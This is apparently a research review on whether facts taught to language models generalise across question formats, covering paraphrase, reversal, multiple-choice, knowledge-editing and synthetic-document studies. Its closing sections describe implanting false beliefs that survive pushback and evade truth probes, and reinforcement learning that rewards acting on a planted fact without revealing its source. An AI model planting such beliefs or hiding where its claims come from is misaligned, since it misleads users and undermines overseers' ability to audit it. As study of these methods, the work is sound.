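The formula for d′ also assumes that the evidence varies equally for true and false statements. Cacioli tested this assumption with three models answering trivia questions, using the average log-probability of an answer as the evidence. In all 42 conditions, the evidence varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones, in some cases nearly twice as much. If the spread in a yes/no test were 1.67 times as large for true statements, the two illustrative models would differ even though both have a d′ of 0.44. For the model that leans to "yes", the average evidence would be higher for true statements than for false ones, by 1.29 times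 the spread for false statements. For the model that leans to "no", it would be slightly lower, by 0.12 times that spread. Cacioli's measure of evidence isn't the same as a preference for "yes" over "no", so his figures may not carry over to yes/no tests. But AUC requires no assumption about the spread, so it is better to calculate it from the answer probabilities where they are available.

A lean toward "yes" or "no" wouldn't explain an AUC well below 0.5. As Laubrock points out, a lean moves all items in the same direction, so it can't make the evidence for "yes" stronger on false items than on true ones. When he asked GPT-5.4-mini to rate its confidence that chat messages were AI-written, the AUC was between 0.20 and 0.34, depending on the prompt. The model was detecting a real difference between the messages but interpreting it backwards.

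### Following one fact through every format

Average scores don't show whether a model gets the same facts right in each format. If it answers 80% of facts correctly in the open-ended format and 55% in the yes/no format, the share it gets right in both could be anywhere from 35% to 55%. Liu and colleagues therefore score each item across all four of their formats. For an item q and a format f, a pass under their two-of-three paraphrase rule counts as 1:

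$$s_f(q) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if at least 2 of 3 paraphrases are correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Two measures follow. Pass@4 is the share of items that the model passes in at least one format, and pass^4 is the share it passes in all four. With |Q| as the number of items, and 𝟙 equal to 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise,

$$\text{pass@4} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\sum_f s_f(q) \ge 1\right], \qquad \text{pass}^4 = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\sum_f s_f(q) = 4\right]$$

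Liu and colleagues divide pass^4 by pass@4 and call the result cross-format robustness. It is the chance that a model passes an item in every format, given that it passes in at least one.

Liu and colleagues say that the ratio filters out items the model can't solve at all, but guessing lets many of them through. The two-of-three rule doesn't help with true/false questions, because a model that guesses at random still passes half of them. On multiple-choice questions with four options, it passes about 16%. Even if it never guesses an open-ended or fill-in-the-blank answer correctly, its pass@4 is 1 − (0.50 × 0.84), or about 58%. With ten options, as in one of the benchmarks they draw on, its pass@4 is about 51%. A rise in pass@4 from 60% to 70% therefore represents more learning than it seems, because guessing alone scores above 50%.

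Guessing inflates pass^4 much less, since the model has to pass the open-ended format too. Suppose a model knew 80% of its facts in the other three formats and guessed at random on every true/false question. Its pass^4 would be 40%, its pass@4 about 92% and its robustness about 0.44. A gap like PersonaQA's would show up in these measures, but identifying the format that caused it would still require the accuracy in each format.

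### Checking that the model understands the question

A low yes/no score on implanted facts could mean that the model can't use the facts in this format, or that it handles yes/no questions badly in general. One control is to put the fact in the prompt: "Maria Silva's favourite sport is hockey. Is Maria Silva's favourite sport cricket?" If the model still fails, the problem isn't retrieving the fact from its weights. If it succeeds, it may only be detecting whether the same sport appears twice. A better prompt would also state that Ahmed Hassan's favourite sport is cricket, so the model has to match each sport to the right person.

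A model can fail this control even if it has taken in the information, because it may represent what is in its prompt without using it to answer. In Laubrock's study, the text given to the models contained everything needed to tell human from AI writing. Simple classifiers trained on the models' activations separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers didn't.

A second control is to ask about well-known facts with the same wording and scoring. García-Ferrero and colleagues show why this is useful, using sentences about ordinary things like birds and bricks. LLaMA-65B, a model without instruction training, was right on 96% of plain statements built from real relations, but on only 1% of those with a random wrong word, because it answered "True" to almost everything. The 11-billion-parameter version of T5 did the same, scoring 97% and under 1%. Flan-T5, a version of that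 model further trained on a mixture of tasks, scored 86% and 95%. A score of 50% on implanted facts would therefore not have shown that LLaMA-65B hadn't learned them.

This control works only if its wording closely matches the test's. Laubrock found that several models without chat training answered poorly when asked whether negated statements were true, even though classifiers could read the truth almost perfectly from the models' activations. A model might therefore pass a control with simple statements and fail a test that contains negations, for reasons unrelated to the implanted facts.

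Researchers should also give the test to the original model before fine-tuning. It can't know the invented people, so it should score about 50%, and a higher score would suggest that the questions contain clues to their answers. Its mix of "yes" and "no" answers also shows any initial bias toward one answer, but fine-tuning can change that bias. As De Lima and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on more labelled claims, the share it accepted fell from 62% to 54% and then rose to 86%, while balanced accuracy stayed between 52% and 57%. The share Mistral-7B accepted fell from 88% to 53%. The fine-tuned model therefore needs its own baseline, such as its answers about invented people whose profiles were left out of the training data.

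## Experiments that train models on new facts and change the question

The PersonaQA result compares two question formats on one set of facts. Other researchers have taught models new facts and then reworded the question, asked for a different part of the fact, or asked for something the model had to work out from the fact. Models failed in all three cases, but not always for the same reason, and some of the failures have little bearing on yes/no questions.

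### Rewording the question

A small model trained on a fact can fail to produce it when the prompt is paraphrased. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) taught Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million weights, the capitals of 1,000 invented countries. Every fact was in the form "The capital of X is Y." They then gave the model various sentence openings and checked whether it continued with the right capital.

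They did this with two copies of the model, both trained identically on the new capitals. Both copies had first been trained on 1,000 other countries. Those earlier facts appeared only as statements in one copy's training data, but in five forms in the other's, including questions and short entries such as "Capital of A: B". The first opening in the table below is the only one that appeared in either copy's training data.

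| Opening | Earlier training on statements only | Earlier training on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |

These are all paraphrases, since the answer is always the same city. The statements-only copy did almost as well as the other copy on the trained wording, so its zeros don't mean it failed to learn the capitals. Training it four times as long on the new facts left its accuracy on the list form ("- Capital of X:") at zero. The last few words before the answer mattered most. In a related run with five kinds of fact, when Jang and colleagues replaced the colon at the end of the list form with "is", accuracy on capitals rose from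 0.2% to 81.4%.

Wording is a less likely explanation for the PersonaQA gap, because those models could answer open-ended questions that were worded in a new way. They are also much larger than the models Jang and colleagues tested, and had learned during chat training to handle many kinds of request. Jang and colleagues expect both differences to matter, but none of their tests used yes/no questions.

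Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *FineTuneBench*, used OpenAI's and Google's commercial fine-tuning services to test whether models could answer reworded versions of their training questions. They trained the models on questions and answers about recent news and about 25 people with randomly generated names. After 30 passes through the data, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the training questions almost perfectly. They also did well on reworded news questions, GPT-4o mini especially, but less well on reworded questions about the invented people. Google's Gemini 1.5 models hardly learned the training questions, so we can't infer a gap between trained and changed questions from their failures.

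Wu and colleagues also changed the year in the news questions to a future one, so the correct response was to decline to answer. All the models did badly, apparently because the rest of the question was familiar enough to trigger the memorised answer. This test is closer to the false version of a yes/no question, because the model has to detect that one detail doesn't fit what it learned.

### Asking for the other end of the fact

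Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". According to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), GPT-4 invented celebrities' names and descriptions for their training data, and the researchers paired them at random. The name always came first for one group of celebrities, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and the description came first for a separate group. Given the second half of a training statement, a fine-tuned model was no more likely to produce the first half than a random alternative.

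Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, found the same thing independently. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, university subject, employer and place of work. Models that could give almost anyone's birth date from their name had close to 0% accuracy when asked to name the person from the date, or even from all six attributes together. Training them on such questions about half of the people didn't improve accuracy on the other half. Accuracy improved only when the biographies put some of the attributes before the name. GPT-4 had a similar weakness on real text. It gave the next sentence of *Pride and Prejudice* 65.9% of the time, but the previous one only 0.8% of the time.

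The likely reason is that these models learn to predict text from left to right. Training on "Maria Silva's favourite sport is hockey" teaches the model to predict the sport from the name, but the objective doesn't train it to predict the name from the sport. Results in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) support this explanation. On one reversal task, Llama scored 0%, while GLM, which was trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80%. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that reversing the training text also helps.

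A reversed question keeps the open-ended format and still tests recall, but it asks for the other half of the fact, so it isn't a paraphrase. A yes/no question supplies both halves. To answer "Is Maria Silva's favourite sport hockey?", a model can recall the sport from the name, which is the direction it learned. So the reversal curse can't explain the PersonaQA gap by itself.

### Choosing from a list

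Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, come closer to a pure change of format. They invented 20 countries, each with a capital, and gave each capital an animal it was famous for. One training text stated each fact in ten ways, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." Another never put the two ends of a fact together directly. It might say that one city is coloured red, Copperton green and a third city blue, and that the capital of Andoria is coloured green. Zhang and colleagues trained separate copies of each model on the two texts. These are the scores for Llama 3 8B:

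| Question | Plain statements | Indirect text |
|---|---|---|
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| The same question with a list of animals to choose from | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Which animal is the capital city of Andoria famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

Only the multiple-choice test asks the same question in a different format. The others ask for the fact in reverse, general knowledge about animals, or a second implanted fact. The change to multiple choice alone lowered accuracy from 100% on the open-ended questions to 58.2% with four options, which corresponds to about 44% of facts known after correcting for guessing. Each prompt included five worked examples, so the model was unlikely to be confused about the task.

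Zhang and colleagues argue that plain statements teach the model which words occur together, which is enough to answer an open-ended question but not much else. To test this, they compared the probability the model gave to "Copperton" after "The capital city of Andoria is" and after "The capital city of Andoria is not". The two probabilities were nearly the same after training on plain statements, but they differed after training on the indirect text. A model that has learned only that these words go together would likely have trouble judging a claim about them.

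They also found that the two kinds of learning were in different parts of the network. When they restored groups of layers to their original weights, open-ended answers depended mainly on the middle layers and multiple-choice answers on the lowest third. They then reset the upper two-thirds of the layers and trained again on the same plain statements, which raised the multiple-choice score from 58.2% to 71.3%. So a model can learn more from plain statements than it usually does, perhaps because it normally fits the text with word associations first and then has little left to learn.

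The indirect text lists several cities and requires the model to work out which one is meant, much like answering a multiple-choice question. Some of the improvement on multiple-choice questions may therefore come from practice, which the word-association account leaves out. Practice explains the gains on reversed and two-fact questions less well.

### Questions that need more than the fact

In their main experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li added a step to the question. They started with models that could state nearly everybody's birth date and 98% of people's university subjects. They then fine-tuned the models on a new type of question about up to 50,000 of the people and tested them on the other 50,000.

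Some questions were about whether a birth month was even-numbered or later than another person's. For others, Allen-Zhu and Li gave each of 100 university subjects an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99, and the model had to compare two people's subjects. It either answered at once or first wrote down the attributes it needed, for example "October; September", and then answered. Writing out intermediate steps in this way is known as chain of thought. With training questions about 50,000 people, the scores were:

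| Question | Baseline | Answer at once | Attributes written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was this person born in an even month? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Was this person born in a later month than that one? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Did this person study a luckier subject than that one? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| How much luckier? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

(Two of the yes/no baselines are above 50% because people can share a month or a subject, which makes "no" slightly more common.)

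The luckiness questions rule out an unfamiliar format and missing knowledge as explanations for the near-chance scores. The models had practised thousands of yes/no questions of exactly this kind and had learned the luckiness scores. When models trained on a mixture of both answering styles wrote down the subjects first, they scored 99.6%, so their weights held everything needed for the answer. The same models scored only 55.0%, little better than guessing, when they answered at once.

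Even the easiest of these tasks, classifying the 12 months as odd or even, took a lot of training. After training on questions about 10,000 people, the models were right only 75.9% of the time when they answered without first writing the month. When they wrote the month first, they got the month right 91.0% of the time and the final answer right 94.2% of the time. They would have scored 95.5% if they had classified every correctly recalled month correctly and guessed on the rest, so nearly all of the remaining errors came from recalling the wrong month.

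Models did well on tasks that only relabelled the attribute, such as giving the birth month as a number, so changing the form of the answer wasn't the obstacle in itself. But models that could state a full date like "October 2, 1996" often failed when asked for only the year, which always came after the month and day in the biographies.

FineTuneBench also has yes/no questions that require a further step of reasoning. For example, after learning that someone weighs 126 pounds, a model had to say whether that person weighed over 150 pounds. GPT-4o mini improved the most, from 38% before fine-tuning to 45% after. Both scores are below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the model may often have declined to answer or leaned towards the wrong answer, and the seven-point rise is hard to interpret. No model improved on comparisons such as "Is Labigih heavier than Faqapi?"

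The main objection to using these results as evidence of brittle knowledge is that answering the questions takes more than recalling the original fact. To say whether someone is over 150 pounds, a model must recall the weight and compare two numbers. To answer Zhang and colleagues' two-fact question, it must recall both facts. If a model could retrieve each fact 80% of the time independently, it would retrieve both only 64% of the time, even if it had stored both correctly. (Researchers have traced some failures on such questions inside the model, which is separate evidence.) A wrong answer therefore doesn't show that the fact is missing. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, it clearly wasn't missing, because the same models could write it down.

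More recent work fits this objection. Hou, An and colleagues (2026), in *From Memorization to Absorption*, test models with simple factual questions, questions that combine several facts and questions that require inference. One example gives a marine biologist's year of birth and the year he became a director, and asks how old he was then. They first fine-tuned a model on questions and answers, then added reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and training favours the better ones. The second stage improved scores on the harder questions, while simple recall stayed about the same. We would expect this if the model already had the facts and needed training to use them.

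### Why a plain yes/no question is a stricter test

Answering "Is Maria Silva's favourite sport hockey?" requires no arithmetic, ranking or second fact. When a model that can name her sport gets this question wrong, there are far fewer possible explanations than for a wrong answer about who is heavier. The PersonaQA result is therefore more puzzling than the failures in FineTuneBench, although the evidence for it is thinner.

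Even this question may have a hidden step. The model may need to retrieve "hockey" and then compare it with the sport in the question, much as Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to retrieve "October" and then decide whether it was an even-numbered month. Their results suggest that this can be difficult when the model has to answer immediately, but that it can be learned with enough practice, since their models eventually reached 95% accuracy on even months.

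But a plain yes/no question also allows a shortcut that the even-month question doesn't. "Maria Silva" appeared with "hockey" in hundreds of training texts and presumably never with "cricket" as her favourite, so a model could recognise the familiar pair without first retrieving the sport. Unless a bias towards one answer hid it, the PersonaQA models neither recognised the pair nor retrieved the sport reliably when asked yes/no questions.

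### A true/false test with the opposite result

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested plain true/false questions on newly trained facts and found nearly the reverse of the PersonaQA pattern. They invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten sentences for each. They fully fine-tuned eight models from the Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion weights. The training text contained no questions. After each pass through it, they checked whether the models could produce the answer and whether they could judge a proposed one.

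In all eight models, verification improved before recall, so for a time the models could reliably judge facts they could hardly ever produce. More training usually closed the gap, though Phi-4 Mini still had one at the end. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, recall collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and levelled off well above recall.

The false questions may partly explain the difference from PersonaQA. The paper's appendix describes items that pair an invented cure with a real disease, such as Hoibalbali with malaria. Davidson and colleagues chose real diseases so that the correct answer would be clear. But a model can answer these items correctly without having learned which cure goes with which disease, by accepting pairs in which both names come from the fine-tuning text and rejecting pairs that include a disease it learned about earlier.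 False questions that use another person's favourite sport prevent this shortcut.

Another of their experiments suggests that the models were indeed relying on familiarity. Davidson and colleagues rewrote the training sentences so that each fact had a new answer, and continued training. The models switched to the new answer on open-ended questions and practically stopped giving the old one. On true/false questions, however, they accepted both. A model that checked a claim by recalling the answer and comparing it would have rejected the old one. (None of the new sentences said that the old answer was now wrong.)

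Davidson and colleagues also looked for these effects in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, using real facts. Songs move up and down the Billboard Hot 100 every week, so the song that held a position last week is a plausible wrong answer for this week. The models rejected songs that had held the position in other weeks less often than they rejected randomly chosen songs from the top ten, and the difference was largest for songs from the week just before or after. A high true/false score can therefore depend heavily on how easy the false items are.

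Familiarity can still be useful. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 could produce the final score about half the time. When given a score to check, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones. If it had only recalled the score and compared it with the one given, it would have accepted about half of the correct ones. It evidently recognised many scores that it couldn't produce. People usually show this pattern, but it was missing from PersonaQA.

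### Model size, varied text and reasoning

Larger models don't consistently have smaller gaps. In Davidson and colleagues' experiments, larger models learned both abilities faster and kept more of their verification ability during later training. When Jang and colleagues trained Pythia models only on statements, the 410-million-weight model had 2.4% accuracy on "The capital of X:" and the 1.4-billion-weight model had 26.6%. But after Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 models on plain statements, the 70B model scored lower on multiple-choice questions (42.5%) than the 8B model (58.2%). They trained the larger model with LoRA and the smaller one in full, so the difference may not be due to size alone. Allen-Zhu and Li repeated their tests with models about 5.5 times larger and data on 50 times as many people, and reached the same conclusions. The PersonaQA gap appeared in models with 8 to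 70 billion weights.

More varied training text helps, but the kind of variety matters. In Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier work, models that had seen only one biography of each person answered 9.7% of simple questions correctly after fine-tuning on questions about other people. With five differently worded biographies in shuffled order, they answered 96.6% correctly. But ten wordings of each fact weren't enough for Zhang and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, and 500 texts about each person weren't enough for PersonaQA's yes/no questions.

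Variety may need to include different uses of the fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) compares training Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on repeated statements of a fact with training them on a mixture of restatements, questions and answers, and implications. After training on repeated statements, accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking, because the models often gave answers that were only approximately right. The mixture reduced this difference to 3 or 4 points. Because the mixture included questions, the format of the training text probably contributed to the improvement, as well as its variety.

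The evidence that reasoning before answering helps is strongest for questions that require a step beyond recall. Such reasoning raised the scores of Allen-Zhu and Li's models from near guessing to almost perfect, as long as the models had been trained to write out the attributes. GPT-4 had the same weakness when it answered at once. It could give the birth dates of the celebrities in the test almost perfectly, but was right only 52.3% of the time about which of two people born between 1900 and 1910 was born first. Writing out the dates first fixed the examples that Allen-Zhu and Li show. That version of GPT-4 dates from 2023, and they found similar failures in GPT-4 and Llama 3 in May 2024.

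The effect of reasoning on plain yes/no questions is less certain. Davidson and colleagues told their models to reason before every answer, which may be another reason those models did so much better than the PersonaQA models, but the researchers didn't test them on the invented facts without reasoning. With GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, more reasoning made little difference to overall verification scores. GPT-5.4 accepted both correct and incorrect statements more often, while Gemini 3's bias towards accepting statements shrank.

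A direct test would be to have the PersonaQA models write down Maria Silva's favourite sport before answering yes or no. If their score then rose to about 90%, the score expected from their recall, the models would be able to retrieve the facts but have trouble using them without writing them out.

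## Facts implanted by synthetic documents and by direct weight edits

The models described so far mostly learned their facts through ordinary fine-tuning, on at most a few hundred texts per fact. Knowledge editing starts from only a single sentence and changes a small part of the weights so that the model completes that sentence differently. Synthetic document fine-tuning uses far more text, with tens of thousands of generated documents that all treat one claim as true. Edited models tend to fail when the question changes, but models trained on synthetic documents can use what they learned in many kinds of task.

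### How an edit changes one fact

Suppose a model correctly completes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French", and an experimenter wants it to say "English" instead. The dominant approach, locate-then-edit, first looks for where in the network a change would most alter the answer. Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing for this purpose in 2022. It tests which of the model's activations most influence the answer. The most influential token is usually the last one in the subject, here the end of "Darrieux", and the most influential layer is the one where changing that token's vector shifts the answer most.

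In that layer, a weight matrix W receives a vector k at "Darrieux" and outputs Wk. With the weights fixed, the editing method uses gradient descent to find a different output, m, that would make the model continue with "English". It then looks for a change Δ to the matrix that brings (W + Δ)k close to m. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, give an objective that covers most of these methods. (This is a different group from the one that devised the four-format test.) In least-squares form it is

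$$\Delta^* = \arg\min_{\Delta}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert (W+\Delta)k_i - m_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_{j=n+1}^{n+u}\lVert (W+\Delta)k_j - m_j\rVert^2\right)$$

The first sum covers the n facts to be edited. The second covers u unrelated inputs whose outputs should not change, so each m_j is the current output Wk_j. The number λ sets how much the second sum counts.

Fine-tuning trains the model on every word of a sentence, whereas the editing objective involves only the vector at the end of "Darrieux". The word "is" comes later in the sentence, so it can influence the edit only through the search for m.

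### What edited models write after "is not"

Liu and colleagues applied nine recent editing methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They made 2,000 edits from each of four standard datasets, in batches of 100. They then gave the models each prompt in its plain form and in a negated form, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not". If an edit successfully changes the answer to "English", the model should complete the plain prompt with "English" and the negated prompt with something else. Only an exact match with the new answer counted.

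The table shows the results for MEMIT, a method from 2023. The last column is from a separate true/false test.

| Model | Dataset | New answer to plain prompt | New answer to negated prompt | New fact judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 64.6% |
| Llama | ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 64.4% |
| Llama | MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 32.8% |
| Llama | Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 60.9% |
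| Qwen | Multi-CounterFact | 93.4% | 72.2% | 37.3% |
| Qwen | ZsRE | 96.5% | 88.5% | 48.8% |
| Qwen | MQuAKE | 69.9% | 45.6% | 14.9% |
| Qwen | Wiki-CounterFact | 58.0% | 14.8% | 13.6% |

The other methods gave broadly similar results. With Llama on Multi-CounterFact, all nine methods produced the new answer for 67% to 77% of negated prompts.

The word "not" also had little effect when the researchers put it in the edit instead of the test prompt. After MEMIT had edited Llama with sentences like "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not English", the model still completed the plain version with the negated answer, in this case "English", 81.5% of the time on Multi-CounterFact.

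Liu and colleagues describe this as a complete collapse on all four datasets, which overstates the Wiki-CounterFact results. There, Llama gave the new answer to negated prompts only 4% to 8% of the time. By a looser measure, it assigned the new answer a higher probability than the old one 76% to 81% of the time.

The paper doesn't report how the unedited models handled the negated prompts, so it's hard to know how much of the failure editing caused. Ordinary fine-tuning on plain statements also left Zhang and colleagues' models largely insensitive to "not". In addition, a model that still has the old fact could correctly complete the negated sentence with "English", because Darrieux's mother tongue was not English. An unedited model would be unlikely to pick the experimenter's chosen language 69% of the time, but this could explain some of the matches.

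The models' structure also makes negation difficult here. They process text from left to right, so the vector at "Darrieux" is the same whether "is" or "is not" follows. The edited layer can't take the negation into account at that token, and the model has to combine the new vector with "not" later. But this applies equally to facts from its original training, which is another reason to want the baseline.

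### Judging an edited fact true or false

For the true/false test, Liu and colleagues joined each prompt to its new answer to make a statement. They told the model that it was a strict fact-checker and must reply only "True" or "False". In 67 of the 72 combinations of model, method and dataset, the model scored lower on this test than on producing the new answer. With Llama on Multi-CounterFact, the nine methods scored 96% to 98% on producing the new answer and 46% to 77% on the true/false test. Qwen's scores were 65% to 94% on producing the answer and 27% to 37% on the true/false test.

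These figures aren't comparable with PersonaQA's 55%. "True" was the right answer to every statement, and the researchers left out statements that the model had called true both before and after the edit. If editing changed none of the model's true/false answers, the score would therefore be 0%, not 50%. The score is roughly the share of statements that the model called false before the edit and true after it, so MEMIT's 64.6% with Llama on Multi-CounterFact means that most of the edits carried over to the true/false format, though many did not.

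The lack of false statements is a bigger problem, because a model that always said "True" after the edit would get full marks. This may have inflated the score of EMMET, another of the nine methods. On MQuAKE with Qwen, it produced the new answer only 38% of the time but scored 74% on the true/false test. The fact-checker instruction could instead make models more inclined to say "False", perhaps Qwen more than Llama. Adding statements with the old answer and with an unrelated one, such as French and Spanish for Darrieux, would show whether either was happening.

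In edited models, an older fact may also interfere with the new one, which couldn't happen in the PersonaQA models. Darrieux appears in the original training data as a French speaker, and a small edit may leave much of that knowledge in place. The model could therefore answer "False" because of the old fact, even if it could otherwise have used the new one. The PersonaQA models had no earlier fact about Maria Silva's favourite sport.

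### The shortcut explanation

Liu and colleagues explain both failures by comparing editing with adversarial attacks on image classifiers. An attacker searches for faint noise that makes a classifier label a picture of a panda as a gibbon, though the picture looks the same to a person. An editing method similarly searches for a small change to the weights that makes the model produce the desired word. Neither search requires the change to make sense. An edit might tie "Darrieux" to "English" without encoding the claim that connects them. The objective rewards the model for saying "English" and includes no cases where it shouldn't, so the researchers think the problem is built into the approach and that better tuning won't remove it.

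The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the researchers compared the models' outputs without tracing how the edited vector produced them. They acknowledge that an edit could pass their tests without depending on meaning.

Researchers had already found that some edited models go back to the old answer when given certain prompts, and that others fail on questions that combine several facts. One group attributed the failures on combined facts to overfitting and proposed MEMIT-LTI, one of the nine methods tested. It didn't help much here. With Llama on Multi-CounterFact, it gave the new answer to 66.9% of negated prompts, compared with 69.4% for MEMIT, and its true/false score was lower (54.4% against 64.6%).

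### Forty thousand documents about one claim

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on far more text about each claim. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) begin with a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. In one such world, professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F rather than the usual 350°F. A language model lists types of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, proposes specific documents of each type, and writes them. It then critiques and revises each one.

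The researchers generated 40,000 documents for each claim, with an average length of about 500 tokens. Generating them cost around $80 per claim with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web texts and put a short marker at the start of each synthetic document, because otherwise the claim tended to appear in unrelated conversations with the trained models. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture with a rank-64 LoRA adapter, using a separate model for each claim in most experiments.

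The 24 false claims fell into four groups by plausibility. Some concerned events after the model's original training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others were false but believable accounts of events covered by that data. "Subtle" claims were technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. "Egregious" claims contradicted basic knowledge, such as gravity following an inverse cube law.

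For comparison, Slocum and colleagues also implanted the same claims with system prompts and with direct weight edits. For each claim, they had Claude write 20 system prompts asserting it and used the most persuasive one. For the weight edits, they used AlphaEdit, one of the nine editing methods that Liu and colleagues tested.

### Tests of belief depth

Slocum and colleagues call the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like knowledge from original training its "belief depth". They test it with many kinds of question:

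| Test | What the model has to do | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended belief | Answer a direct question about the claim | Free text |
| Downstream task | For example, write code for a smart oven | Code or other finished work |
| Causal implications | Describe safety rules for heat in a commercial bakery | Free text |
| Fermi estimate | Estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment | Rough calculation |
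| Adversarial system prompt | Answer a direct question after a warning that its training included something false | Free text |
| Critique | Say what is false in a text that agrees with the claim | Free text |
| Debate | Defend its answer over four turns against another model | Free text |
| Multiple choice | Choose between the implanted version and the true one | One option |
| Context comparison | Read a true and a false universe context and pick the likelier | One of two |

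Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each free-text answer better fitted the false claim or the truth. The researchers excluded ambiguous answers from the scores.

None of these tests is a plain yes/no question, but some of the open-ended questions come close because they name both possible answers. One asks whether a 2022 amendment on abortion in Kansas passed or was defeated. (Voters defeated it. The implanted claim is that it passed.)

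### Which claims held up

Models trained on documents answered consistently with the implanted claim in all kinds of tasks, except with some of the egregious claims. They used the claims in code and in estimates several steps removed from them. All the documents were in English, but the open-ended results were the same for questions in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Warning the models that they had learned something false made only a slight difference. In debates, the models often argued back and cited details from the universe context.

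Longer reasoning didn't undo the training either. Slocum and colleagues told Qwen3-32B to look for contradictions and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens before answering. At most 10% of the time, it changed its position partway through. This fits the idea that the claim was available throughout, though the researchers point out that these models may not have been trained to question what they know.

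A claim's plausibility strongly affected how well training implanted it. The researchers measured plausibility as the probability the model assigned, before training, to the false option in multiple-choice questions. On most tests, this probability accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims.

Whether the model used an implanted fact still sometimes depended on the task. After training on documents about the inverse cube law, the model used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This looks a lot like brittle knowledge, but as with the edited facts, the model could still draw on a correct version from its original training.

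System prompts worked well on tasks and estimates, but prompted models abandoned the claims much more readily under pressure than document-trained models did. When asked about the Kansas vote, a prompted model and a document-trained model both said the amendment had passed. The researchers then told each model that its answer came from another model with false beliefs, and asked it to find the error. The prompted model correctly said that voters had defeated the amendment. The document-trained model disputed a detail of the resulting abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed.

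Telling a model to pretend that a claim was true also produced high scores on open-ended and multiple-choice questions, but the scores dropped when the prompt asked the model to examine its own reasoning. A model that is only pretending can therefore give consistent answers across the two formats.

AlphaEdit did poorly on nearly all the tests. It often implanted one aspect or consequence of a claim but not the rest. The comparison puts editing at a disadvantage, because these methods change a single association between a subject and an object, while the universe contexts were detailed stories. Slocum and colleagues had to break each story into single-sentence edits, some with long and awkward subjects. Trying many more rewordings of each edit did not consistently improve the results. The complexity of the claims probably contributed to the poor results, but it can't be the only cause, because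 Liu and colleagues found that editing also works poorly on one-sentence facts.

The researchers also trained linear probes on the models' activations to separate true general-knowledge statements from false ones, then applied the probes to the implanted claims. In both document-trained and prompted models, the probes classed most of these claims as true, except the most egregious ones. A stricter probe was trained on examples of false implanted claims and tested on one it hadn't seen. It detected most of the false claims, but missed all the document-implanted claims about events after the original training data and three of the five about earlier events.

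### Holding a claim under repeated pushback

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to avoid a separate training run for each claim. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about 1,025 facts and put a system prompt before each document that stated its fact inside a special tag. At test time, they put a new false fact in the tag and checked whether the model treated it as prior knowledge.

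In their pushback test, the user quotes the claim and asks what the model knows about it and whether it is accurate. The user then objects twice, the second time saying that authoritative references state the opposite. A model passes only if it endorses the claim at first and still does so after both objections. With 80 facts and four conversations about each, the results were:

| Model, with the false fact in its prompt | Still held the claim after two objections |
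|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.6% |
| Trained on documents with tagged facts | 47% |
| The same, with added reinforcement learning | 55% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded the model for acting on the tagged fact without mentioning where it came from. The researchers' other tests measure something close to this behavior, so they warn that a better score after this stage may not mean a deeper belief. Models trained separately on 10,000 documents about each claim resisted pushback better than either tagged version.

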